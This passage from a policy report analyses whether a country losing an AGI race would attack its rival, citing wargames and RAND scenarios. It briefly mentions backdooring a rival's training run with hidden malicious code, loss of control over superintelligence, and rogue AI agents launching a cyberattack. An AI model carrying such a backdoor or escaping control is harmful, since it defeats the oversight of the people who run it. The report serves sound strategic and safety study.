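The leading country's submarines and missiles would still work as well as ever at the time of the attack, because its AI advantage would lie in the future. The laggard would be as vulnerable to retaliation as either superpower was in 1972, and more vulnerable than the United States was when it considered attacking the Soviet Union or China.

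For most of the Cold War, each superpower could expect its deterrent to work about as well the next year as it did that year. But a laggard that believes its rival will gain a decisive AI advantage may expect to lose its deterrent if it waits, so it may attack even though it fears retaliation as much as ever.

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks Chinese leaders who faced a decisive defeat in the race for AGI might feel much as Japan's leaders did in 1941. A desperate government can choose a disastrous war because accepting the status quo looks worse. The comparison is limited because the United States could not then destroy Japan in an afternoon, and Japanese leaders could at least hope for a short war and a negotiated peace.

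Katzke and Futerman think a laggard could have a similar hope. It might attack with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons and expect its rival to keep the war limited, because both sides want to avoid a nuclear exchange. Scholars of nuclear strategy call this the stability–instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a smaller fight. The laggard's arsenal would discourage the leading country from escalating, which could make a limited attack seem safer.

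### How much belief an attack requires

An invented example shows how these risks combine. Suppose the laggard's leaders count nuclear war as a loss of 100 and domination as a loss *L* of 60. They believe they will be dominated with probability *b* if they wait. If they attack, the attack escalates to nuclear war with probability *e*. If it does not escalate, it stops the rival's programme with probability *q*. If it neither escalates nor stops the programme, the chance of domination is still *b*.

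Waiting has an expected loss of *bL*. Attacking has an expected loss of 100*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*)*bL*. The attack is the better choice if

*b* > 100*e* / (*L*[1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*)]).

| Chance of nuclear war (*e*) | Chance of stopping the programme otherwise (*q*) | Belief in domination needed (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.93 |
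| 0.2 | 0.1 | No belief is enough |

If an attack carries a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war and otherwise has an even chance of success, it is justified only if the leaders think domination is more likely than not. If they can reduce the risk of nuclear war to 5 per cent, a probability of domination of about one in six is enough. A government that would never bomb its rival's data centres might therefore still try to secretly sabotage them. But when an attack is both dangerous and unlikely to work, even near-certainty about domination barely justifies it.

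The example assumes that a failed attack leaves the laggard no worse off than if it had waited. In practice, the leading country would probably be angrier and less merciful after an attack. If domination after a failed attack means a loss of 80 instead of 60, the belief needed in the first row of the table rises from 0.56 to 0.71.

Expecting war has the opposite effect, which is why Burdette and Demelash's fourth variable matters. Suppose the leaders think nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of happening even if they wait, perhaps over Taiwan. The belief needed in the first row then falls from 0.56 to 0.33, because waiting is now dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. The island's status was already in dispute, and its factories now make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

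The formula shows which of the four estimates matter most, and that the laggard's leaders could favor an attack without being certain of any of them. But no government decides whether to attack by putting numbers into a formula, and leaders who dread nuclear war might refuse any gamble that could cause one.

### What leaders believe about AI

In the formula, *b* is a belief, and it may be badly wrong. James Fearon may be right that AI cannot disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, but a lagging state's leaders will hold back for that reason only if they agree with him. Mueller argues that the actual pace of AI progress matters less to peace than what decision-makers expect. Miles Brundage makes a similar point in the same collection, warning that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent.

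American leaders talk about AI as a contest with a single winner. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his claim that the United States is leading China and will stay ahead. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that actions were needed to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

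It is hard to tell how much of this reflects belief in a decisive advantage. "Winning AI" could just mean selling the most chips and software, and politicians said similar things about earlier technologies without expecting the winner to rule the loser. But a Chinese official has to consider the possibility that Trump means his slogan literally.

There is less evidence about China's leaders, and it points the other way. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because they expect to copy it quickly and put it to better use. A government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories, not attack them, because an attack would destroy what it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders may also doubt that the US government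 could control an AGI built by a private company.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. By disempowerment he means that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. He expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely, but notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China could be taken by surprise.

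The 70 per cent figure is a forecast of what China would come to believe, and other informed people would put it much lower. Delaney writes in a separate essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, that a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive advantage. One reader replied that he had studied the question and put the chance below 10 per cent, because undermining a nuclear deterrent is so hard. He thought governments would be sceptical too. Another reader expected other governments to see even superintelligence mostly as a harmless commercial product while its military uses grew gradually and out of sight.

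These differences would affect whether leaders attack. In the invented example, leaders who put the probability of a decisive AI advantage at 0.5 would wait if the risk of nuclear war were 20 per cent and attack if it were 5 per cent. Leaders who put the probability at 0.1 would wait in both cases.

Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to be sceptical for now. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and people with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This scepticism could lead policymakers to neglect the danger of losing control of AI, but it makes preventive war less likely. The scepticism might not last. Delaney points out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s, yet governments had organised their defences around it within a few decades.

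The belief that an advantage would last is easier to challenge, since AI companies' leads over one another have been short so far. Mueller assumes that even after AGI arrives, countries will need more than a few years to build it into their economies and armed forces. A laggard that expects the same has time to copy the technology and see whether the threat is real. In the passages Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash think attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

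Doubting that they would get a chance to recover could be enough to make leaders consider an attack, though, even if they weren't sure the advantage would be permanent. The leading country could use even a short period of superiority to stop them from catching up. Companies' leads over each other have been short, but that may not reassure leaders, because a government can bomb its competitors.

Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may be more willing to attack, but keeping them ignorant also seems wrong. The dilemma is less severe if advisers also explain the obstacles, such as how hard it would be to find every submarine, because a leader who has heard only that superintelligence brings victory is more dangerous. Mueller advises a leading country with an insecure rival not to oversell what AGI can do. He doubts that the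 US government could keep expectations modest even if it tried, because companies have a strong incentive to oversell AGI to investors.

### Promises that nobody could enforce

Delaney applies Fearon's account of the commitment problem to superintelligence. A country that breaks a treaty usually loses trade and allies. A decisive advantage would remove that penalty, since by definition other countries could no longer constrain the country that held it. The leading country might promise today to respect its rival's independence and share the wealth, then change its mind once no one could stop it.

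Both countries could lose a great deal from a preventive attack. As Delaney observes, the lagging country objects to what the leading country might do with superintelligence. If the leading country could guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave the lagging country alone, the lagging country would much prefer that to risking nuclear war.

The leading country might also decide that subduing its rival wasn't worth the trouble. Delaney separates a decisive advantage, which makes victory almost certain, from an overwhelming one, which makes it possible with almost no losses. Even with a decisive advantage, the United States could find that confronting China diverted resources from very rapid growth, ended profitable trade and, if some Chinese weapons still worked, put American cities at risk. China's safety would still depend on American leaders making the same judgment every year,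 and Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change abroad.

Technology might make promises easier to believe. Delaney suggests that advances in lie detection could show whether leaders meant to keep a treaty. He also suggests training the AI to refuse to help its country disempower others. He adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that such an AI would have to block any attempt to build a replacement that lacks this safeguard.

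Lie detection would show only what leaders intended on the day of the test, and their successors might want something else. An AI that refuses to help with conquest could outlast a change of government, but the lagging country would have to know that the model it had inspected was the one in use. The leading country would also have to give up control over its most valuable weapon, which Delaney thinks the United States may be reluctant to do.

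Even a sincere and binding promise would cover only what the leading country's government chose to do. If that government lost control of its superintelligence, the system could disempower both countries, and Delaney points out that this would be no better for China than American domination. A trailing country that feared this loss of control would have a reason to attack even if it trusted its rival completely.

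The third premise is therefore strong if it means that no promise could remove the fear entirely. But partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. In the first row of the table, a government attacks if its belief is 0.6 but waits if it is 0.5, so a safeguard that lowered the belief of the laggard's leaders from 0.6 to 0.5 would prevent the attack.

### Whether an attack could stop an AI programme

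The possible targets Mueller lists are laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models themselves and the people who build or finance them. Delaney ranks the methods of attack by severity. The least severe are cyberattacks on data centres and training runs, followed by untraceable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables, and then the assassination of leading researchers. The most severe are missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would burn out electronics across the continental United States. He expects China to be much less willing to use the more severe methods.

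*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is currently very concentrated and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. Both claims can be true, because an attacker might disrupt the largest training run by hitting a few sites but would have to hit many more to stop the country from starting again elsewhere.

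Rapid growth also makes destroyed hardware easier to replace. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and an attack destroys 90 per cent of it. If the chip factories and building programme are unharmed, the country regains its old total in about 11 months. It reaches four times that total less than four months later than it would have without the attack. The government could shorten the delay for its main AI project by giving it chips that serve ordinary customers.

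Attacking the chip factories would do more lasting damage, since it would cut off future supply. But it would work best years before superintelligence was near, when the leading country had yet to get most of the chips it needed and the case for attacking was weakest. Many of the factories are in Taiwan, so an attack on them could also start the war that both sides fear.

Cyberattacks would carry a lower risk of escalation, but Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether they would work. An attacker could try to make the leading country distrust its own models. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use its best AI for military work, which a decisive advantage would require. This seems more promising than destroying computers one by one, although engineers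 might be able to check the model or train a clean one.

The leading country could prepare for attacks. Burdette and Demelash, as quoted by Clark, recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that progress doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Delaney mentions underground data centres and training spread across many locations. He adds that building these defences would take time and money, perhaps enough for China to catch up. In that case the threat of attack would slow the leading country even if the attacks failed.

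High-altitude nuclear explosions might be harder to defend against. Delaney thinks a few could set American AI back by years by damaging the power grid as well as the chips. But they would also be a nuclear attack on the United States. In the invented example, no attack is worthwhile if it has at least a 60 per cent chance of causing nuclear war, however likely it is to stop the programme. The most effective methods may therefore be useless to a government trying to avoid ruin.

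An attack that only delays the leading country is worthwhile only if the laggard can use the extra time. Delaney counts an attack as significant if it sets American AI back by at least six months, whereas Robert Johnson thought that even a delay of four or five years did not justify bombing China's plants in 1964. Six months could matter more in AI if the two countries were close and the laggard kept working. If the leading country retaliated by wrecking the laggard's data centres, the gap might not close. Mueller thinks a country that is losing the race might still accept the exchange, as a chess player would give up a rook for a queen.

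### Knowing when to attack

Governments can count a rival's missiles, but they have no agreed way to tell how close it is to superintelligence. Delaney notes that satellite images can help estimate the size of a data centre but can't show which algorithms it runs. Outsiders will know even less if companies stop releasing their best models, though spies could fill some of the gaps. Rendall and colleagues add that measurements of AI capability are imprecise even with access to the system, so two governments could draw different conclusions about the balance of power from the same model.

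*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A leading country can advance gradually, with somewhat larger data centres and longer training runs, and never give its rival a clear occasion to act. Delaney describes even the start of recursive self-improvement, when AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, as a fuzzy, continuous process.

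Whether a warning could be useful also depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves too fast, the laggard may not notice in time, and if it improves too slowly, the leading country may never gain a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years probably falls in between and would give China time to respond. Within that period, an earlier attack would have more left to prevent and would probably cause a longer delay, but it would rest on weaker evidence.

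Bad intelligence could therefore prevent an attack or cause an unnecessary one. In 1964, American analysts misjudged which Chinese plants mattered, even though a uranium enrichment plant is much easier to recognise than an algorithm. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, because governments could misread each other during it. She argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Transparency could correct exaggerated fears, but Delaney points out that it could also alarm a laggard by showing how far behind it is. A faster race would give governments less time to misread each other, but also less time to check an alarming report before acting on it.

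The fourth premise is probably the weakest as stated. A single attack is unlikely to stop a large country's AI programme for good, and the laggard would have to guess when to attack. But a government might still attack if it thought a year's delay could save it.

### Submission or the risk of nuclear war

The argument also requires leaders to regard submission as a disaster. In the first row of the table, the belief needed is 0.56 when *L*, the loss they assign to submission, is 60. It falls to 0.37 when *L* is 90, and when *L* is 30, even certainty is not enough.

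The lower figure would suit a laggard that expected to keep a working deterrent for its most important interests and to lose influence only elsewhere. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should aim for something similar. It recommends making the US AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter hostile military uses of AI, whatever course the technology takes. A laggard that could do this would not have to choose between attacking and submitting.

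Leaders may judge the loss differently from the people they govern. Delaney's definition of disempowerment includes the removal of the Communist Party. Some Chinese citizens might live comfortably after that, but Party leaders might see it as losing everything. Leaders who expected prison or exile could accept a risk of nuclear war that most of their population would refuse.

China might be especially alarmed at losing its deterrent because of how it thinks about strategy. Katzke and Futerman write that Chinese strategists emphasise an "asymmetric strategic stability" that depends on mutual vulnerability. China has relied on having enough weapons to retaliate, without matching the larger American arsenal. That policy would lose its basis if a rival were no longer vulnerable. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but it could attack data centres without breaking that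 promise.

Rendall and colleagues think either superpower could go to war against a nuclear-armed rival over computing, though they find this hard to imagine because computing seems so harmless. They cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States risked nuclear war. They think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if the other side's best AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

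The Cuban case supports a more limited conclusion. Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites to point to, and he chose a naval blockade over an air strike partly because it gave the Soviet Union time to back down. He accepted some risk of nuclear war but kept looking for ways to reduce it. A laggard who thought the same way would probably begin with sabotage or an ultimatum and leave missile strikes until later, with the danger that each step makes the next seem more reasonable.

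Burdette and Demelash also expect leaders to look for a way to avoid nuclear war. In a passage that Clark quotes, they suggest that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they faced an irrevocable shift that would leave them at the mercy of enemies set on destroying them. But those leaders would also have to believe that force could prevent the shift without causing a general war that brought the same fate. This makes the fifth premise less demanding than it sounds, because leaders who persuade themselves that the war will stay small may attack without ever deciding that submission is worse than nuclear war.

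Assuming that the United States is on course to develop superintelligence alone, Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China expects to be disempowered and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance that it delays American AI by at least six months through attacks. The chance of both is therefore about 42 per cent. This is not an estimate of the chance of war, because a successful campaign of cyberattacks would count.

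His estimate is therefore compatible with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely. The five premises make a fairly strong case that a frightened country that was behind would try sabotage, but a much weaker case that it would knowingly start a major war. Sabotage would still be dangerous, since neither side could be sure how the other would respond. Delaney notes that governments already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. Attacks on American soil would seem less extreme if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

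### The leading country's own temptation

Katzke and Futerman identify three situations in which a country could race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war: its rivals don't realise what is at stake, they don't know about the project, or they think they can win. Katzke and Futerman reject the first because people who favour racing assume that governments understand the stakes, and the second because the project would be too big to hide. China might be in the third situation today. But a trailing country that thinks it can win also threatens the leading country's advantage, which gives the leading country a reason to attack first.

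Burdette and Demelash find that preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is relatively more likely than preventive war to prevent one. A retitled version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes this comparison about preventive attacks rather than preventive war.

There are good reasons to expect this. A government that already had AGI would know what it could do, so it would be less likely to dismiss a rival's programme as science fiction. Its AI could help it find targets and break into their networks. The government might also recognise signs from its own experience and believe that the rival was only months from AGI.

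On the other hand, the leading country would have less to lose by waiting. If its rival caught up, it would lose its superiority but could still be a secure great power. Suppose that loss is only 30 in the formula, and that better tools reduce the risk of nuclear war to 5 per cent and raise the chance of success to 80 per cent. The leading country would then attack if it thought its chance of losing its lead was above about 21 per cent. If the risk of nuclear war were still 20 per cent, that threshold would be about 79 per cent. Its temptation therefore depends heavily on whether AGI really makes a limited attack safer or only makes its leaders think so.

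The timing would also differ, because a laggard has to act before its rival's AI is ready, while a country whose lead is growing can wait. A leading country has the strongest reason to attack when its lead is valuable but shrinking, as the American nuclear monopoly was in the late 1940s. Its AI might not be able to stop retaliation then, so attacking would still put its own cities at risk.

Some American analysts already want the government to prepare for this decision. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, examines how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. Jacob Stokes, who works at CNAS and once worked in the White House, has argued that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres, to stop China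 from achieving AGI.

A government that plans an attack may never order it, as the American plans of 1963 against China's nuclear plants showed. But Chinese officials can read about such proposals, and may reasonably conclude that China could be attacked even if it does nothing. In the invented example, a laggard had to believe that the probability of a decisive AI advantage was at least 0.56 before attacking made sense. Adding a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war if it waited lowered that threshold to 0.33. American preparations to stop a Chinese AGI could therefore make China more willing to attack first.

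## What players do when retaliation is in doubt or AGI is near

No government has had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of superintelligence, so the nearest thing to direct evidence comes from games. One research team tested how players behave when they doubt that a nuclear deterrent will work. RAND and several other groups asked players to respond to news that AGI is close or has arrived. None of these games puts a team in exactly the position of the laggard, which has working weapons today but expects to lose their protection. Some of them come close enough, though, to strengthen or weaken parts of the argument for preventive attack.

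### A nuclear crisis with a cyber weakness

A game about cyberattacks comes closest to a controlled test. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) put 580 players in 115 teams through the same crisis. They varied only what each team believed about the two sides' nuclear command systems, the networks leaders use to control nuclear weapons.

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, was just as strong and also had nuclear weapons on several kinds of launcher. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed region of Our State, declared the region its own and said it would defend it by any means, including nuclear ones. In the second, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and, according to the briefing, was considering using them preemptively. After each scenario,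 the team wrote a response plan, choosing from 16 possible actions, and the players explained their reasons in a survey. The two scenarios took about three hours in total.

The researchers randomly assigned teams to have an "exploit", a "vulnerability", both or neither. An exploit was a way to break into Other State's nuclear command system. According to the handout, an attack would probably succeed and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, though for an unknown length of time. The attack would be fairly hard to trace at first, and nobody knew how long the team would keep its access. A vulnerability, described in nearly identical wording, meant that Other State had the same kind of access to the team's own system.

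They deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one is likely to be. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how governments behave. If this weapon had made no difference, a weaker one would probably not have made one either.

If doubt about retaliation makes states strike first, the vulnerable teams should have used nuclear weapons most often, because a team that might soon lose its arsenal has a reason to use it early. If doubt makes states careful, those teams should have held back. The researchers also considered whether confidence is the greater danger, in which case the teams with an exploit would be the most aggressive.

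### How the teams behaved

In the first scenario, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive military moves. About 40 per cent launched cyberattacks on military targets and 30 per cent on civilian ones. A third put their nuclear forces on alert, but no team used nuclear weapons.

The teams were much more violent after the invasion. In the second scenario, 88 per cent used special forces, 85 per cent launched air attacks and 78 per cent attacked at sea, although only 37 per cent invaded Other State in return. Nuclear alerts rose to 81 per cent. Nine per cent of the teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit.

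| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

If the four groups were about the same size, the 21 and 11 per cent figures for nuclear use represent roughly six teams and three teams. These numbers are small, but if the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine teams would be ones that had it would be well under 1 per cent. The difference between the two figures is much less certain, because nine teams could easily split six to three by luck.

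Doubt about their own ability to retaliate did not make teams strike first. No response plan gave fear about a vulnerability as the reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players whose team had a vulnerability and no exploit, about 60 per cent said after the first scenario that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use, and 48 per cent said so after the second. One explained that the team "didn't think we'd be able to" use its weapons, and another wrote of doubts about whether "our nuclear deterrence was real".

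These answers fit the first-strike calculation, although the players didn't explain them that way. A team that fears its launch orders won't get through has less to gain from giving them. It would reveal its willingness to start a nuclear war, but it might destroy nothing, and Other State's weapons would still work.

### Confidence and the disarming strike

The exploit teams, by contrast, each had reason to think they could stop Other State from retaliating, at least for a while. In the earlier calculation, with a gain of 10, a loss of 100 and no loss from doing nothing, the threshold for attacking was a 91 per cent chance of success. After an invasion, doing nothing also brings a loss. If that loss is 20, the threshold falls to (100 − 20) / 110, or about 73 per cent. A team told that its cyberattack had a "high probability of success" might well think it had reached that level.

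Even so, about four in five exploit-only teams did not use nuclear weapons. This is the best evidence yet that players will hold back when they have reason to think the enemy can't retaliate. The teams may have feared that the cyberattack would fail or wear off too soon, but fear of certain retaliation can't explain their restraint.

But many teams that avoided nuclear weapons still tried to disarm their rival. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack Other State's nuclear forces or the system that controlled them. Twenty used only the cyberattack, and 19 combined it with other kinds of attack. The remaining four teams, none of which had the exploit, planned to attack the nuclear forces without it. One exploit-only team planned to break into the command system, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, retake its territory and make Other State surrender.

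By this report's definition, the team's combination of a cyberattack and conventional attacks on Other State's weapons was a disarming first strike, although the team would look restrained if we counted only the nuclear weapons it used. If the cyberattack had worn off before the conventional attacks were finished, Other State would have regained control of its surviving weapons at about the worst moment, while its enemy was still trying to find and destroy them.

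Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in a cyber weapon is more dangerous than fear of one. They point out that players tended to stress the exploit and play down the vulnerability, though both came with the same warnings about uncertainty. The charge of overconfidence is only partly fair, because players had read in the handout that the attack would probably work. Using it wasn't unreasonable, and the vulnerable teams clearly took the same claim seriously when it was about themselves. The teams without an exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of them planned a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command, although there was nothing in their briefing about having such a weapon.

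Many players also called the cyberattack less escalatory than the alternatives, apparently because it was covert and caused no visible damage. That makes it tempting in a crisis, but Other State could interpret the sudden loss of control over its nuclear weapons as the start of a nuclear attack.

### Mutual vulnerability without nuclear war

Teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability faced a small-scale version of mutual vulnerability, since each side could disable the other's nuclear command. In the first scenario, they used their cyber weapon about half as often as exploit-only teams, 45 per cent of which used it. In the second, 92 per cent of the vulnerable teams used it, compared with 82 per cent of exploit-only teams. Some vulnerable teams explained that they had to assume the enemy was already inside their own system, so they attacked first to buy time.

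In the Pentagon's 1983 game Proud Prophet, the prospect of retaliation restrained players less once their side was losing. A threat that deters in peacetime can even become a reason to attack if players think the rival is about to carry it out. Some propose that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. This also relies on mutual vulnerability, so it matters whether that vulnerability still restrains states in a severe crisis.

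Some teams cited nuclear retaliation as a reason to hold back, including teams that left their exploit unused. One team with both the exploit and the vulnerability chose to leave Other State's command system working "to avoid unintended effects". That worry is sensible, since a government that can't communicate with its submarines can't order them to stand down.

Schneider and colleagues give more credit to the nuclear taboo. They quote a vulnerable team that called using nuclear weapons "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first", and a player who was "overruled and impeached" by teammates for wanting to use them. Another player proposed disabling Other State's ability to retaliate and then finishing it off with nuclear weapons, but the group refused.

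The groups' refusals are impressive, but the case for a taboo has the same weakness as it did in the Cold War records. Players said they wanted to avoid nuclear war "at all cost" and to avoid "catastrophic losses and deaths", but people might say this either because they object morally or because they expect to be hit themselves. The control teams, which had neither an exploit nor a vulnerability, faced an enemy that could certainly retaliate, so their record of no nuclear use is little evidence of moral restraint. The exploit-only teams are more informative, and they used nuclear weapons more often than any other group, at 21 per cent. If a taboo restrained most of them, it was weaker or less widely shared than the overall rate of 9 per cent suggests.

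### Dead hands

Vulnerable teams didn't strike first, but some took the dangerous step of giving lower-level commanders the authority to launch, or planning to let machines do it. One team wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders" so that Other State would know an attack could not save it. Another, which had both the exploit and the vulnerability, ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. It planned to tell Other State about this order.

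Goldstein and Salib had suggested that a state might respond to a superior AI power by letting its commanders act without orders from the capital. Players thought of this themselves within a couple of hours. Cutting the line to the capital can't stop such commanders, but giving them this authority raises the risk of an accidental war.

The two habits would be most dangerous together. Four in five exploit-only teams attacked the enemy's nuclear command in the second scenario, often believing this was the milder option. Some vulnerable teams told their commanders to answer exactly that kind of attack with nuclear weapons. If an exploit-only team had played against one of these vulnerable teams, the likely result would have been a nuclear war that neither had chosen. The experiment could not produce this outcome, because each team responded to fixed scenarios instead of a live opponent and nobody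 ruled on the results of its plan. The fixed scenarios did allow the researchers to compare 115 teams fairly.

### From a cyber weakness to an AI lead

An AI lead would be more like the exploit than like anything the Cold War players faced, because it might let one side find or disable the other's weapons. The exploit teams' behaviour therefore supports Burdette and Demelash's view that a country which already has AGI may be more tempted to attack than one trying to catch up. Players also did not know how long the exploit would give them access. Schneider and colleagues connect their behaviour to what the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay call the cyber commitment problem, in which a temporary opening in the enemy's defences creates pressure to follow up with other forces before it closes. A government with a large but shrinking lead in AI would face similar pressure.

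The vulnerable teams' behavior is a less reliable guide to how the laggard would act. Those teams held back partly because their weapons might already be useless, a doubt the laggard would not yet have.

The threat in the game was also immediate. Other State had invaded and was considering a nuclear attack, so an attack on its forces would have been preemptive. Players were not asked to start a war in peacetime because of what a rival might become. The two states were also exactly equal apart from the cyber weapon. In the survey, players said how their plans would change against a stronger or weaker enemy. For the first scenario, most thought an imbalance would make conventional attacks more attractive, and at least 40 per cent in each case expected to do more in cyberspace. These answers are guesses about their own behaviour, but they do not suggest that an economic or military gap between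 two AI powers would encourage restraint.

The players were recruited at 12 runs of the game in places including Harvard, Norway, Argentina and Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Seventy-one per cent were American and 56 per cent had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only about 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise. Senior officials were more careful than students in the games Pauly studied, so a cabinet might be more careful than these teams. The researchers leave a detailed comparison by expertise for later work, but note that nuclear and cyber experts were among the players who used their exploits.

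### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's exercises deal with AGI directly. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe their format most fully in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Between 10 and 16 people spend two hours on a crisis the designers wrote in advance. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the president's most senior security officials, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. After an expert briefs them, they discuss options drawn up by an imaginary staff and recommend a course to the president. In a second turn, they receive worse or more complicated news. The players need no preparation and represent their office only loosely.

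RAND's Rich Girven says the team ran 52 sessions using nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play by policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. The scenarios include Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* later reports that the centre behind the series has run hundreds of simulations.

The purpose of the series affects what we can learn from it about restraint. Its designers think the government is more likely to make AI policy in response to crises than in advance. They want to know what players would need to find out and what capabilities and plans they would want to have ready. Girven describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction. Smith and colleagues say a search for trends across many runs will come later. A note-taker in such a session is listening for missing capabilities and may not record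 why players did not pursue a suggestion to bomb something.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) draws on six runs of the scenario most relevant to preventive war. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already crossed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

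The first turn came close to the test that is missing from the Cold War records. Players learned that a rival might soon be much stronger, while their own nuclear weapons worked as well as ever. They had to judge for themselves whether AGI would give China a lasting advantage, and whether the 12-month target was even realistic. Their conclusions shaped what they recommended.

Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead urged a more aggressive response that would require skipping normal government procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up their own. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return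 for an understanding with China.

The argument for preventive attack would predict these differences. Its first two premises are that AGI brings a decisive advantage and that the advantage lasts, and the players who believed something like this were the most willing to take risks.

An aggressive response could stop well short of an attack. Many of the suggestions that Predd and colleagues report were domestic: investing capital, relaxing energy regulations and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Such measures would accelerate the race and might alarm China, but they resemble the build-up in NSC-68 much more than the bombing plans of 1963. A team that thinks it can still win the race has an obvious alternative to war, which is to race faster. In the second turn, the players learn that an American company may already have won.

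The link between belief and aggression in Two Moonshots is also weaker evidence than the cyber experiment, where the researchers randomly chose which teams had an exploit. The players in Two Moonshots brought their own beliefs, and someone who already wanted to confront China might readily accept that AGI would be decisive because it supports confrontation. The designers could test whether the belief itself makes people aggressive by telling half the groups that experts expect a lasting lead and the other half that experts expect rivals to catch up within a year.

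RAND's main findings from the exercise don't include fear of nuclear retaliation by name. The closest is a concern for "strategic and crisis stability", which usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Some players evidently saw that a bold move on AI could have nuclear consequences. The findings don't show how many held back because of this, and a group discussing subsidies and electricity has no particular reason to bring up nuclear retaliation.

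Six runs would in any case be too few to rule out an attack. Even if none of six independent groups recommended one, the true rate of such recommendations could be as high as about 39 per cent (at that rate, six groups in a row would decline to recommend an attack about one time in 20).

### Who did it, and what counts as an attack

Two other RAND scenarios are less about rivalry, but they raise difficulties that players in the Cold War games seldom faced. Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times, begins with a massive cyberattack on the United States that nobody can trace. About a week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. Smith and colleagues found that the response players wanted depended on whom they blamed, and that the measures they favoured against China, terrorists or a rogue AI were too different to combine.

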